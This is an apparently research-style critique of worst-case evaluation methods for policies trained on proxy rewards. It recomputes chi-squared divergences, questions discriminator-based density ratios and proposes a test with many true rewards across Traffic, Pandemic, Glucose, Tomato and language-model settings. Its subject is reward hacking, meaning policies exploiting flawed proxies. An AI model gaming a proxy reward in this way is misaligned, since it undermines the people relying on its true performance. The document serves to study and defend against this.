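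In the lockdown example, suppose the closest covered day had strict rules, was rated 5, and is one lockdown stage away from total closure. If one stage can change the rating by at most 2 points, total closure has a rating between 3 and 7. The program's interval then shrinks to [6.43, 6.51], which is entirely above the past average of 6.4, so the program passes. Even if one stage could change the rating by 3.5 points, the program would at worst match the past average. An official may find it easier to judge whether a change that large is realistic than to choose a floor for something that has never happened.

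Khan and colleagues tested the method on an hour of visits to Yahoo's front page in 2009. The site had picked articles at random, so they could compare their intervals with an estimate that needed no extrapolation. They simulated an old rule that withheld half the articles from readers who seemed unlikely to click, and evaluated new rules that withheld them from fewer readers. For the largest change they highlight, 16.8% of the data points had no overlap with the old rule. A fitted model overestimated the click rate. With $L=1$, the smoothness assumption gave an interval 73.5% narrower than the Manski bounds.

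They advise starting from the standard a policy has to meet and working out how much smoothness that requires, rather than fixing $L$ in advance. For one of the less drastic changes, they could guarantee a click rate of at least 4.5% as long as $L$ was no more than 0.5.

Records can show that a proposed $L$ is too small, but it may take many of them. In an experiment on a yeast data set, a limit of 2 was compatible with the fitted model in every trial with 4,000 data points but in only 10.6% of trials with 10,000. The check also uses only covered cases, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes may change much more sharply where there are no data.

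The traffic task shows how that could happen. A car creeping up the on-ramp has almost the same speed as a parked one, but the drivers behind the parked car never reach the highway. An evaluator who measured similarity by speed would estimate a tolerable commute for those drivers. The assumption works only if the measure of distance includes whatever makes the new behaviour harmful, which may be what the proxy left out.

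Off-policy evaluation starts from real outcomes for the covered cases, such as clicks. Reward hacking adds a further difficulty because the lockdown designer lacks true rewards even for covered days, and has only a proxy and an assumed correlation. To compute an interval like the one above, the designer therefore needs people to rate a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. The designer could use the same ratings to estimate the correlation level.

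Overlapping intervals can also mislead when two policies share the same unknown. Suppose a second program has a covered contribution of 6.30 and closes everything on 1% of its days. Its interval, [6.30, 6.40], overlaps with the first program's [6.37, 6.57]. But whatever rating total closure receives, the first program is better by at least 0.07. To compare policies, an evaluator should calculate an interval for the difference between them.

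### Collecting the missing labels

Floors and intervals are ways to evaluate a policy despite missing rewards. Another view is that the evaluator should collect those rewards by running the new policy in a simulator, picking out the moments the existing data doesn't cover and asking people to rate them. For bandits, *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) examines supplementing old records with new data.

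Liu and colleagues suggest collecting ratings to estimate the correlation level, but those ratings have to come from the reference policy's behaviour, so they can't cover behaviour it never shows. A designer who could collect only 200 ratings would have to decide how to divide them between the two kinds of behaviour.

There is a strong case for having people rate some uncovered pairs, because when a policy rarely visits them, errors in the ratings have little effect on its overall score. If a policy is on uncovered pairs 1% of the time and 100 independent ratings of those moments have a standard deviation of 3, their average has a standard error of 0.3. The resulting error in the policy's overall score is only 0.003. The simulator does most of the searching. In Tomato, Max-Min reaches an unseen pair about once in 100,000 steps, so finding one takes a long simulation, but people have few moments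 to judge.

A hundred ratings can still miss a rare disaster. If all of them are favourable, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of the uncovered moments are disastrous. If 3% were disastrous, with a reward of −10,000 each, the score would fall by 3 points even at an uncovered occupancy of 1%. The evaluator therefore still needs a floor, though only for the few uncovered moments that nobody checked rather than for all of them.

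Ratings of unfamiliar behaviour are also less reliable. A person who rates a simulated total closure has to predict how the public would react, with no real closure to learn from. Ordering a real one would show the reaction, but it could do the damage the evaluation is supposed to prevent. Khan and colleagues similarly note that trying every action at random guarantees overlap but can be unethical or too expensive when the stakes are high.

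Labels become less useful once designers train on them. If the reward includes a penalty for total closure, a retrained program may find some other measure that no government has tried, and the evaluator must then label a new set of uncovered pairs. The repair method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues allows for this by collecting new comparisons in every round, but people must keep rating new behaviour as long as training continues.

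## Where the views part: whether the worst-case number can be estimated

A worst-case score combines the assumed correlation level, the policy's proxy return and its chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. The evaluator chooses the correlation level and can measure the return by running the policy. The divergence is harder to measure because it depends on the density ratio, which matters most for pairs the reference policy rarely visits. Liu and colleagues treat this mainly as a problem of training the estimator well, but their published scores give reasons to doubt that training is enough, at least in the larger simulators.

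### Three ways to obtain the density ratio

In a small discrete environment such as Tomato, the evaluator can count visits to each state-action pair. Liu and colleagues record runs of both policies, add up the discounted visits to each pair, and divide one policy's share of the visits by the other's.

The estimated divergence comes out too low when counting misses a rare pair. Suppose the new policy visits a pair once in 1,000 steps and the reference policy visits it once in a million. The true ratio is 1,000, and the pair adds 1 to the chi-squared divergence. In 100,000 recorded steps of the reference policy, the pair has a 90% chance of never appearing, in which case it looks uncovered and drops out of the calculation. If it appears once, the estimated ratio is 100 and the pair adds only 0.1.

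In Traffic, Pandemic and Glucose, the states contain continuous measurements, so exactly the same pair rarely occurs twice. The evaluator instead trains a discriminator, which takes a pair and outputs a number $d(s,a)$. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log(1+e^{d})\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\big[\log(1+e^{-d})\big].$$

The first term penalises high outputs on the reference policy's pairs, and the second penalises low outputs on the new policy's pairs. For any single pair, the two penalties balance when $e^{d}=\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{ref}}$, so the exponential of a perfectly trained discriminator's output is the density ratio. The evaluator then averages over $n$ pairs that the new policy visited:

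$$\widehat{\chi^2}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(e^{d(s_i,a_i)}-1\big).$$

Language models don't need a discriminator. Each model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word), and multiplying these along an answer gives the answer's exact probability under each model. Liu and colleagues use an estimator from Laidlaw and colleagues, which averages this quantity over answers from the new model:

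$$\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}+\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}-2.$$

The middle term averages 1 under the new model, so it doesn't change the expected result, but it keeps each answer's contribution from being negative.

The average can be wrong even when the ratios are exact. Suppose a trained chatbot gives a certain kind of answer once in 10,000 answers, and the reference model gives it once in 10 billion. The ratio is a million, and these answers add 100 to the divergence. Liu and colleagues sample eight answers per prompt. With 1,000 prompts, there is a 45% chance that none of the 8,000 answers is of this kind, and the estimate then leaves out the whole 100.

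### The divergence behind the published scores

A discriminator adds a larger source of error. If its output on a pair is too high by 2.3, the estimated ratio is ten times too high. Averaging over many pairs doesn't help much, because one enormous ratio can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones.

Liu and colleagues do not report the divergences themselves, but anyone can recover them by solving the worst-case formula for $\chi^2$:

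$$\chi^2=E^2+\frac{(rE-\text{worst case})^2}{1-r^2},$$

where $E$ is the normalised proxy return. ORPO's score in Pandemic is −5.31 million at $r=0.7$. The proxy return is negligible beside that, so the calculation is 5.31 million divided by 0.714, squared, or about $5.5\times10^{13}$. The same calculation gives about $4.2\times10^{8}$ for ORPO in Traffic, from a score of −19,600 at $r=0.3$.

| Environment | ORPO | ORPO\* | Linear Max-Min | Max-Min | Evaluation sample |
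|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 55 trillion | 39 trillion | 0.9 trillion | 8,000 | 20 runs |
| Traffic | 420 million | 200 million | 160 million | 80,000 | 200 runs |
| Language model | 6 | – | – | 1 | 8 answers per prompt |

Glucose is missing because its result depends heavily on the unit of the proxy return, which is unclear.

If the average ratio is 55 trillion, at least one pair must have a ratio that high, and the reference policy's occupancy of that pair must be below one in 55 trillion. The Pandemic training batches contain 3,860 steps, which would be exactly 20 runs of 193 steps. At that length, the reference policy would need nearly 300 billion runs to visit the pair once on average. Twenty runs can show that the policy rarely or never visits the pair, but they can't distinguish one visit in a million steps from one in 55 trillion.

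The rest comes from how the discriminator extrapolates. For a pair that only the new policy visits, the loss at an output of 10 is already about 0.00005. Raising the output to 40 lowers the loss by less than that but raises the ratio from 22,000 to about $2\times10^{17}$. With no reference data nearby to push the output back down, its final value depends on the learning rate, the number of updates and the shape of the network. One pair with an output of about 40, among 3,860 ordinary ones, would be enough to produce ORPO's Pandemic score.

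### Scores that disagree with one another

A policy's divergence from the reference policy doesn't depend on the correlation level the evaluator assumes. Liu and colleagues trained a Traffic policy at $r=0.3$ and scored it at four correlation levels, so all four scores should imply the same divergence.

| Correlation level in the evaluation | Published worst case | Implied chi-squared divergence |
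|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2,794.63 | 7,900,000 |
| 0.3 | −268.31 | 80,000 |
| 0.5 | −82.07 | 9,400 |
| 0.9 | −22.03 | 3,400 |

The highest implied divergence is over 2,000 times the lowest. A different proxy return wouldn't explain this, since no single combination of proxy return and divergence fits all four scores. The implied divergence also falls at each higher level of $r$ for the other two Traffic policies in the same comparison, so something in the calculation probably changes with $r$.

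The Tomato scores, which come from counting, pass the same test. For each of the four policies, a single proxy return and a single divergence reproduce all four published scores to within 0.09. The implied divergences range from about 2 to 84. The formula therefore works when the ratios come from counts, although counting may have missed some rare pairs.

ORPO's scores in the wider Pandemic search are erratic too. The nine penalty strengths lie between 0.035 and 0.080, and Liu and colleagues write that the resulting policies differ only marginally. The policies' true returns are similar, yet their worst-case scores imply divergences from 5.7 billion to 300 trillion. Some of these policies may visit more unusual states than others, but the estimation error could easily be larger than those differences.

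### What more discriminator training changes

Liu and colleagues blame part of the problem on ORPO's original code, which updates the discriminator only a few times in each round of policy training. In Traffic, the discriminator's loss stays around 1.4. A network that outputs zero for every pair has a loss of $2\log 2\approx1.39$, so this discriminator has learned almost nothing, and the divergence estimate used in ORPO's penalty should be close to zero.

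With much longer training, the loss in Traffic falls below 0.2. At that level, the discriminator typically gives the correct policy a probability of about 90%. This is a clear improvement if it also holds for new data, but a network can also lower its loss by memorising its training data, and this one makes 200 passes over each batch of 40,000 pairs.

ORPO\*, which uses the longer training, has about half of ORPO's uncovered occupancy in Traffic (0.018% instead of 0.038%) and about half its implied divergence. Better estimates during training seem to keep the policy closer to the reference. Training time rises from 5 hours to 10 in Traffic and from 7 hours to 37 in Glucose. Liu and colleagues stopped discriminator training early in Glucose and Pandemic because further updates barely lowered the loss.

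They found no uncovered pairs in those two environments, but acknowledge that the discriminator may need more training or may be unable to capture rare events. They also report that its outputs stayed small there. In Pandemic, "small" can't mean much more than "finite", because an average ratio of 55 trillion requires an output of at least 31.6 on some pair. If the days on which ORPO incurs political cost are uncovered, as they appear to be, the correct output for them is infinite.

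In the continuous environments, Liu and colleagues count a pair as uncovered only if the discriminator's output is infinite or diverges numerically, so the cutoff depends on the computer's number format rather than on what the reference policy did. If they kept the usual 32-bit format, the exponential overflows at an output of about 88.7, and a pair with an output of 88 would count as covered, with a ratio above $10^{38}$. This explains how Linear Max-Min can have no uncovered pairs in Traffic but an average ratio of 160 million.

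### What the error bound assumes

Liu and colleagues also prove that the discriminator's error shrinks as the sample grows. Their Theorem 2 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[\,|\tilde L-L|\,\big]\le C\left(\gamma'+\sqrt{\frac{\log(M/\delta)}{n}}\right)^{1/2}.$$

Here $L$ is the true ratio, $\tilde L$ is the estimate and $n$ is the number of samples. $M$ is the number of reference functions needed to approximate everything the network can represent, and $\gamma'$ is the error of that approximation. Apart from $\gamma'$, the bound shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving that part takes 16 times as much data.

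The proof assumes that the network can represent the true ratio and that every ratio lies between two positive constants, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. These limits rule out uncovered pairs, whose ratio is infinite, and pairs that only the reference policy visits, whose ratio is zero. Liu and colleagues suggest enforcing the limits by clipping the ratios during training. But clipping changes only the estimate, so if the true ratio is above the upper limit, the network can no longer represent it and the first assumption fails.

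The constant $C$ is too large for the bound to be useful as a margin of error. If we ignore $\gamma'$ and all ratios lie between 0.01 and 100, the detailed version of the theorem guarantees an average error below 0.1 only with more than $10^{28}$ samples. Real errors are probably far smaller than the bound, but the theorem doesn't prove this for the 3,860 pairs in a Pandemic batch.

The theorem also averages the error over the reference policy's behaviour, which gives rare pairs little weight. If a pair has a reference occupancy of one in a million and a true ratio of 1,000, but the discriminator estimates the ratio as 1, the average error rises by only about 0.001, while the estimated chi-squared divergence is too low by about 1. The error bound can therefore be small even when the worst-case score is badly wrong.

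### Discriminators and distant distributions

This weakness also appears outside reinforcement learning. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann found in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) that classifiers usually estimate density ratios well when the KL divergence between two distributions is below about 20 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Across a wider gap, which they called a density chasm, the estimates are often severely inaccurate. They attributed this to limited samples and found that exponentially more data reduces the error only linearly.

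The KL divergence can't exceed the logarithm of the average ratio, so if the published scores are right, it is at most 31.6 nats for ORPO in Pandemic and 19.9 in Traffic. Pandemic may therefore exceed 20 nats, the rule of thumb for when ratios become too hard to estimate, while Traffic may not. But the worst-case score may still be unreliable below 20 nats, because it depends on the chi-squared divergence, which is much more sensitive to the largest ratios.

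Rhodes and colleagues' remedy is to build a chain of intermediate distributions, estimate the ratio between each neighbouring pair, and multiply the results. A ratio of ten trillion could be split into thirteen ratios of about ten each. The method needs only samples from the intermediate distributions, not their formulas. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) describes the underlying difficulty as a loss that becomes flatter around its optimum as the distributions move apart. It also describes a version with infinitely many steps, which performs better and avoids having to choose how many to use.

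Each classifier in a chain learns from two neighbouring distributions, but the evaluator then applies it to samples from the two original distributions, which may look quite different from its training samples. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) argues that this mismatch can cause large errors and proposes a multinomial logistic regression method to avoid it.

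*Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (2025) speeds up a related method and makes it more accurate for the same number of training steps. One of its tests uses two normal distributions whose means differ by four standard deviations in every dimension. This difference amounts to 8 nats per dimension, so three dimensions are enough to exceed the 20-nat rule.

These methods could make the Traffic and Pandemic scores more reliable if both policies visit the same pairs at very different rates, but they can't produce a meaningful finite ratio for a pair that the reference policy never visits.

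### Checks an evaluator can run

The *effective sample size* shows whether there is enough data for the score to mean anything. If an evaluator reweights $n$ independent reference samples to represent the new policy, they are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+\chi^2}$$

samples from the new policy itself. At a divergence of 6, 8,000 chatbot answers are worth about 1,100. In Pandemic, 3,860 steps are worth about half a step for Max-Min and less than a billionth of a step for ORPO. Max-Min's score of −63.29 looks far more believable than ORPO's −5.31 million, but it too implies a divergence that the sample is too small to confirm.

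An underestimated divergence can make the effective sample size look healthy, so the evaluator should also test how the score responds to clipping. Suppose one pair among 3,860 is responsible for ORPO's Pandemic score and the others have ratios near 1. Leaving out the small proxy term, the score changes like this:

| Largest ratio allowed | Worst-case score |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | −1.15 |
| 1 million | −11.5 |
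| 100 million | −115 |
| No limit | −5.31 million |

A score that changes this much depends mainly on the limit, so it is less trustworthy than one that stays the same over a wide range of limits. Even when the score is stable, clipping removes the guarantee that it is a lower bound on the true return.

The third check is to train a discriminator on some runs and test it on others. Each run should go entirely into one set or the other, since neighbouring days aren't independent. If the loss is much higher on the held-out runs, the network has memorised its training data. The estimated ratios should also average 1 over held-out reference data, since the true ratio does.

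Retraining the discriminator with several random seeds shows how much the score depends on the trained network. If a few pairs dominate the score, changing the discriminator's outputs for those pairs by 0.1 moves it by about 5%. The published spread for ORPO's Pandemic score is only 0.2%, so it probably doesn't include variation from retraining the discriminator.

The evaluator should also avoid reusing the discriminator from policy training. Max-Min trains its policy to keep the estimated divergence low, and the policy can do this by staying near the reference policy or by finding pairs whose ratios the discriminator underestimates. A new discriminator is less likely to make the same errors. The evaluator can first try the new discriminator in Tomato, where counts provide an independent estimate for all but the rarest pairs.

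## Where the views part: whether a good worst case predicts a good true return

Even if an evaluator could estimate the worst-case score perfectly, a health official would still want to know whether lockdown programs with better scores tend to do better on what people care about. Liu and colleagues report true returns and worst-case scores for dozens of policies, but they don't work out how closely the two rankings agree. The comparisons below use their published figures but do not appear in their paper.

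### Comparing training methods

The simplest check is to compare every pair of methods in an environment and see whether the one with the better worst-case score also has the better true return.

| Environment | Highest true return | Best worst case | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | ORPO | Max-Min | 2 of 6 |
| Pandemic | Linear Max-Min | Max-Min | 5 of 6 |
| Glucose | Max-Min | Max-Min | 3 of 3 |
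| Tomato | ORPO | ORPO\* | 0 of 3 |
| Language model | ORPO | Max-Min | 0 of 1 |

The two measures agree on 10 of 19 pairs, close to what chance would give. In Traffic, ORPO comes first on true return and last on worst case. In Tomato, the order reverses completely, though with only three policies this would happen by chance one time in six. The agreement in Glucose is also weaker than it looks, because the true returns of Max-Min and ORPO\* differ by less than the variation between training runs.

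Including the reference policy increases the disagreement. Its worst-case score is 0 by definition, which is higher than the score of any of the sixteen trained policies, yet only ORPO in Pandemic has a lower true return than the reference policy. With these comparisons included, the two measures agree on 11 of 35 pairs.

The formula for the worst case explains how this can happen. Over the correlated reward set, a policy's lowest and highest returns are equally far from the middle:

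$$r\,E\ \pm\ \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-E^2}.$$

If two policies have similar proxy returns, the one with the lower worst case therefore has the higher best case. A very low worst case means that the evidence leaves the policy's return very uncertain, and the true reward may still favour the policy. That seems to have happened with ORPO in Traffic.

### Comparing policies from one method

The worst-case score separates Max-Min policies from each other better. Liu and colleagues trained Max-Min at nine correlation levels in each of four environments, and ORPO at the nine matching penalty strengths. The table gives the rank correlation between worst-case score and true return, where 1 means the same order and −1 the opposite order.

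| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine Max-Min policies | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Nine ORPO policies | −0.20 | 0.14 | −0.27 | 0.37 |

The ORPO figure for Traffic depends on reading the two positive scores there as misprints that lack a minus sign, because the formula can't produce them. The worst case can't exceed $rE$, where $E$ is the normalised proxy return. A score of 1,200 at $r=0.1$ would therefore need $E$ to be at least 12,000, and 46,200 at $r=0.2$ would need at least 231,000. The proxy scores in the main Traffic comparison are all below 4.

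A designer who can't see the true reward could pick the policy with the best worst-case score. The next table shows the true returns this rule would have produced.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomato |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 5.96 |
| Max-Min, picked by worst case | −750 | −11.01 | −48.2 | 7.79 |
| Max-Min, highest true return | −733 | −11.01 | −33.3 | 8.24 |
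| ORPO, picked by worst case | −1,064 | −12.02 | −88.1 | 0.84 |
| ORPO, highest true return | −670 | −11.45 | −50.9 | 0.84 |

In each of the four environments, the rule picks a Max-Min policy that beats the reference, although only 13 of the 36 Max-Min policies do. Picking at random would succeed in all four about 1% of the time. For ORPO, the same rule picks a policy that does worse than the reference in every environment, though only by 0.01 in Pandemic. In Traffic, it picks one of only two ORPO policies that do worse than the reference.

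Failed training probably explains much of Max-Min's result. At a low correlation level, the penalty for leaving the reference policy is very strong, so the trained policy should stay close to that policy. Liu and colleagues also started training from a copy of the reference policy in Traffic, Pandemic and Glucose. But the Glucose policy trained at a correlation level of 0.1 ended at −169,300, far below the reference's −79,700. Training must have made the policy worse, which lowered its score on both measures.

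ORPO's nine Pandemic policies have such similar true returns that errors in the estimated divergence could easily determine their order. This doesn't explain the poor result in Glucose, where ORPO's true returns range from −94,400 to −50,900.

### Scores at different correlation levels

These rankings are flawed because Liu and colleagues scored each policy at the correlation level used to train it. In Tomato, the Max-Min policies trained at correlation levels of 0.4 and 0.7 have almost the same worst-case scores, −1.37 and −1.33, but raw true returns of 8.24 and 0.16. The worst-case scores are minima over different sets of rewards, so their closeness means very little.

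To see how the level affects the score, write $D$ for the remainder $\sqrt{\chi^2-E^2}$ and differentiate the formula:

$$\frac{d}{dr}\Big(rE-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,D\Big)=E+\frac{r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\,D.$$

If the policy's proxy return $E$ is positive, this slope is always positive, so a higher level raises the score even if the policy stays the same. If $E$ is negative, the score falls until $r$ reaches $|E|/\sqrt{\chi^2}$ and rises after that.

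The effect can reverse a ranking. Suppose one policy has $E=0.5$ and $D=1.5$, and another has $E=1$ and $D=3$. The first scores higher at both 0.3 (−1.28 against −2.56) and 0.9 (−0.20 against −0.41). But an evaluator who scored the first at 0.3 and the second at 0.9 would compare −1.28 with −0.41 and choose the second.

In Glucose, the correlation level alone has a rank correlation of 0.93 with the Max-Min policies' true returns, so it could explain much of the worst-case score's 0.97. This is less of a problem in Traffic and Pandemic. The divergence there is so large that the proxy term hardly matters, and dividing each score by $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ roughly adjusts the scores to a common correlation level. This changes each of the four rank correlations for those environments by less than 0.1.

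Liu and colleagues also scored some Max-Min policies at several fixed levels. In Traffic, the policies trained at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 rank in that order both at every level and by true return (−750, −1,034 and −1,337).

In Tomato, the ranking of the policies depends on the evaluation level. At 0.4, the good policy, which was trained at that level, scores −1.37, and the bad one, trained at 0.7, drops to −1.82. But the policy trained at 0.1 beats both with −1.12, although it waters almost nothing and has a true return of 0.13. Based on a fit of the formula to the published scores, the good policy overtakes it only at evaluation levels above about 0.65. An evaluator who cautiously assumed a weak proxy would therefore have chosen the wrong policy.

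ORPO looks better at a fixed level too. In each of the four environments, the main comparison and the wider search both include an ORPO policy scored at the level chosen for that environment. In all four, the policy with the better worst case also has the better true return. The two policies differ a lot in Tomato, where worst-case scores of −1.51 and −9.20 go with true returns of 9.10 and 0.16, but only slightly in Traffic and Glucose.

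### How the correlation level was chosen

Liu and colleagues said they would choose the level with the best worst-case score, but in Tomato they used 0.4 even though 0.2 scored better. The policy trained at 0.4 spends the least time on uncovered pairs, but that doesn't fully explain the choice. Even with a reward floor of −120, about the lowest plausible value for a garden with no watered tomatoes, that policy would rank only fourth of the nine.

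That policy also has the highest true return in Tomato. But Liu and colleagues can't have chosen every level by true return, because they would then have chosen 0.4 in Traffic and 0.8 in Glucose.

They advise designers who know nothing about $r$ to start with a moderate value, and they found 0.3 to 0.4 the most robust range in the two environments where they tested policies across levels. That advice would have failed in the other two environments, where Max-Min policies trained at 0.3 and 0.4 fall well below the reference in both Pandemic (about −19 against −12) and Glucose (about −118,000 and −114,000 against −80,000).

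### Estimating the level from labels

The alternative is to measure $r$ on $n$ labelled samples of the reference policy's behaviour. Sample correlations have a skewed distribution, so Fisher's method first converts the measured correlation $\hat r$ to a quantity that is roughly normal:

$$z=\tfrac12\log\frac{1+\hat r}{1-\hat r},\qquad \text{standard error}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}.$$

With 100 independent labels and $\hat r=0.4$, $z$ is 0.424 with a standard error of 0.102. Its 95% interval is 0.225 to 0.623, or about 0.22 to 0.55 as a correlation. Over that range, the worst-case score of the good Tomato policy runs from about −1.5 to −1.0. Narrowing the correlation interval to 0.05 on each side would take about 1,100 labels.

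Liu and colleagues suggest using the lower end of the interval, or allowing the correlation to take any value within it. If the policy's proxy return is positive, both options give the same score, because the lowest correlation is always the worst.

A hundred steps from one run provide much less information, because today's infections and lockdown stage largely determine tomorrow's. If each reward has a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring days, a standard approximation divides the sample size by $(1+0.81)/(1-0.81)$, or about 9.5. The hundred days then count as about ten independent ones. The interval widens to between −0.28 and 0.81, so the designer couldn't be confident that the proxy and the true reward were even positively correlated.

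It's better to label one step from each of a hundred runs. To match the definition of $r$, the designer should choose step $t$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, which gives early steps the same extra weight that discounting does.

Random errors by raters also pull the measured correlation towards zero, which makes the score too cautious. If raters miss what the proxy misses, the measured correlation comes out too high, and more labels won't correct it. More labels also give no information about uncovered pairs, which aren't part of $r$ as Laidlaw and colleagues define it.

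### Regret over correlation levels

Liu and colleagues suggest another way to handle an unknown $r$, which they have not tested. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for a policy's worst-case return at level $r$. Its regret at that level is the distance from the best worst case that any policy could achieve there:

$$\text{Reg}(\pi,r)=\max_{\pi'}J_r(\pi')-J_r(\pi).$$

The designer then picks the policy whose largest regret over all correlation levels is smallest. This applies minimax regret to the correlation level instead of to individual rewards. A plain minimum over levels would judge every policy with a positive proxy return at the lowest level on the list, and using regret avoids this.

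The Tomato scores allow a small trial with the four policies that Liu and colleagues evaluated at four levels.

| Level used in training | Largest regret over the four levels | Raw true return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 8.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 7.80 | 0.37 |

The policy with the best regret score has the lowest true return of the four. If the reference policy is included, it ranks first, because it scores 0 at every level and the others all have negative scores. Four policies are too few to judge the method, and better-trained ones would change the regrets. But the trial shows that regret over $r$ has the same weaknesses as the worst-case score it is based on.

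### The reply that a guarantee is not a forecast

Someone who defends the worst-case score can answer that it is meant as a lower bound on the true return, not a prediction of it. An engineer who certifies that a bridge can carry at least 10 tonnes isn't wrong if it can carry 50, and a bridge certified for 5 might carry even more. Laidlaw and colleagues make a similarly limited claim for their own bound, which is that if a designer can raise it above zero, the true return must be higher than the reference policy's.

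This answers the complaint about rankings, but all the credible published scores over the full correlated reward set are negative, so the guarantee doesn't ensure an improvement for any of those policies. Raising a score from −5 million to −63 improves the bound but may not improve the policy.

The Tomato results can be used to test whether the lower bound holds. The policy trained at 0.1 has a raw true return 5.83 below the reference policy's. Liu and colleagues appear to normalise by dividing by 0.5, which would make the difference −11.7, far below the supposed worst case of −1.34. Uncovered pairs can't explain the gap, because the policy spends only 0.14% of its time on them and no pair can have a negative number of watered tomatoes.

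A mistake in the units could explain why the published figures appear to break the bound. The bound would hold if the true reward's standard deviation were at least 4.35 on this scale, nearly nine times the divisor. Counting may also have missed rare pairs and made the divergence estimate too small. Until someone settles which explanation is right, the published figures can't be used to confirm that the bound holds, even in the simplest environment.

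### An experiment that could settle it

Studies of reward models already test whether a measure of quality predicts performance. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which a reward model puts the better answer first. This measure treats all mistakes as equally harmful, but the paper shows, for a simplified kind of policy, that some mistakes make little difference to training and others help. For example, scoring a mediocre answer too low can stop training from settling on it when a better answer exists.

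They then built versions of ranking accuracy that weigh the harm of each mistake, and compared them with how well language models performed after training. Across several data sets and model families, the new measures usually predicted performance better than ordinary ranking accuracy, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. These measures assess the reward before training, whereas a worst-case score assesses the finished policy, but that score could be tested the same way, by comparing it with true performance.

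To test whether worst-case scores predict true returns, we mainly need more true rewards. With one per environment, we can't tell whether ORPO did well in Traffic because its policy is good or because that reward happened to suit it. Researchers could write, say, 50 true rewards for each environment, many of them with features that the proxy lacks, and fix the list before training anything. Rewards written after seeing the policies could unintentionally favour one method.

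Scoring the policies under extra rewards would take little computing time, since recorded runs are enough to score a policy under any reward. Training enough policies would take most of the time. With 40 policies in an environment, a rank correlation near zero has a margin of error of about 0.3. At the training times Liu and colleagues report, 40 policies would take about 40 hours in Tomato and up to 400 in Traffic. Tomato is the natural place to start because the researchers could count visits instead of training a discriminator.

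For each reward, researchers would measure its actual correlation with the proxy under the reference policy and check whether any true return fell below the bound for that correlation. They would also need policies with positive scores, to test whether these always beat the reference. They couldn't get them by following the reference policy most of the time and a trained policy occasionally, because this shrinks both terms of the formula in proportion and leaves the score's sign unchanged. Quantilizers are better candidates because they select from the reference policy's behaviour by proxy reward.

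To test prediction, the researchers would score every policy at the same correlation level and compare the ranking with the share of the 50 rewards on which each policy beats the reference. They should also test rankings based on the proxy return alone and the chi-squared divergence alone. In Traffic and Pandemic, where the divergence far outweighs the proxy return, the worst-case score at a fixed level ranks policies almost entirely by their distance from the reference policy. If distance alone predicted true returns just as well, the worst-case score would still be useful as a guarantee, but evaluators would have no reason to prefer it as a forecast.
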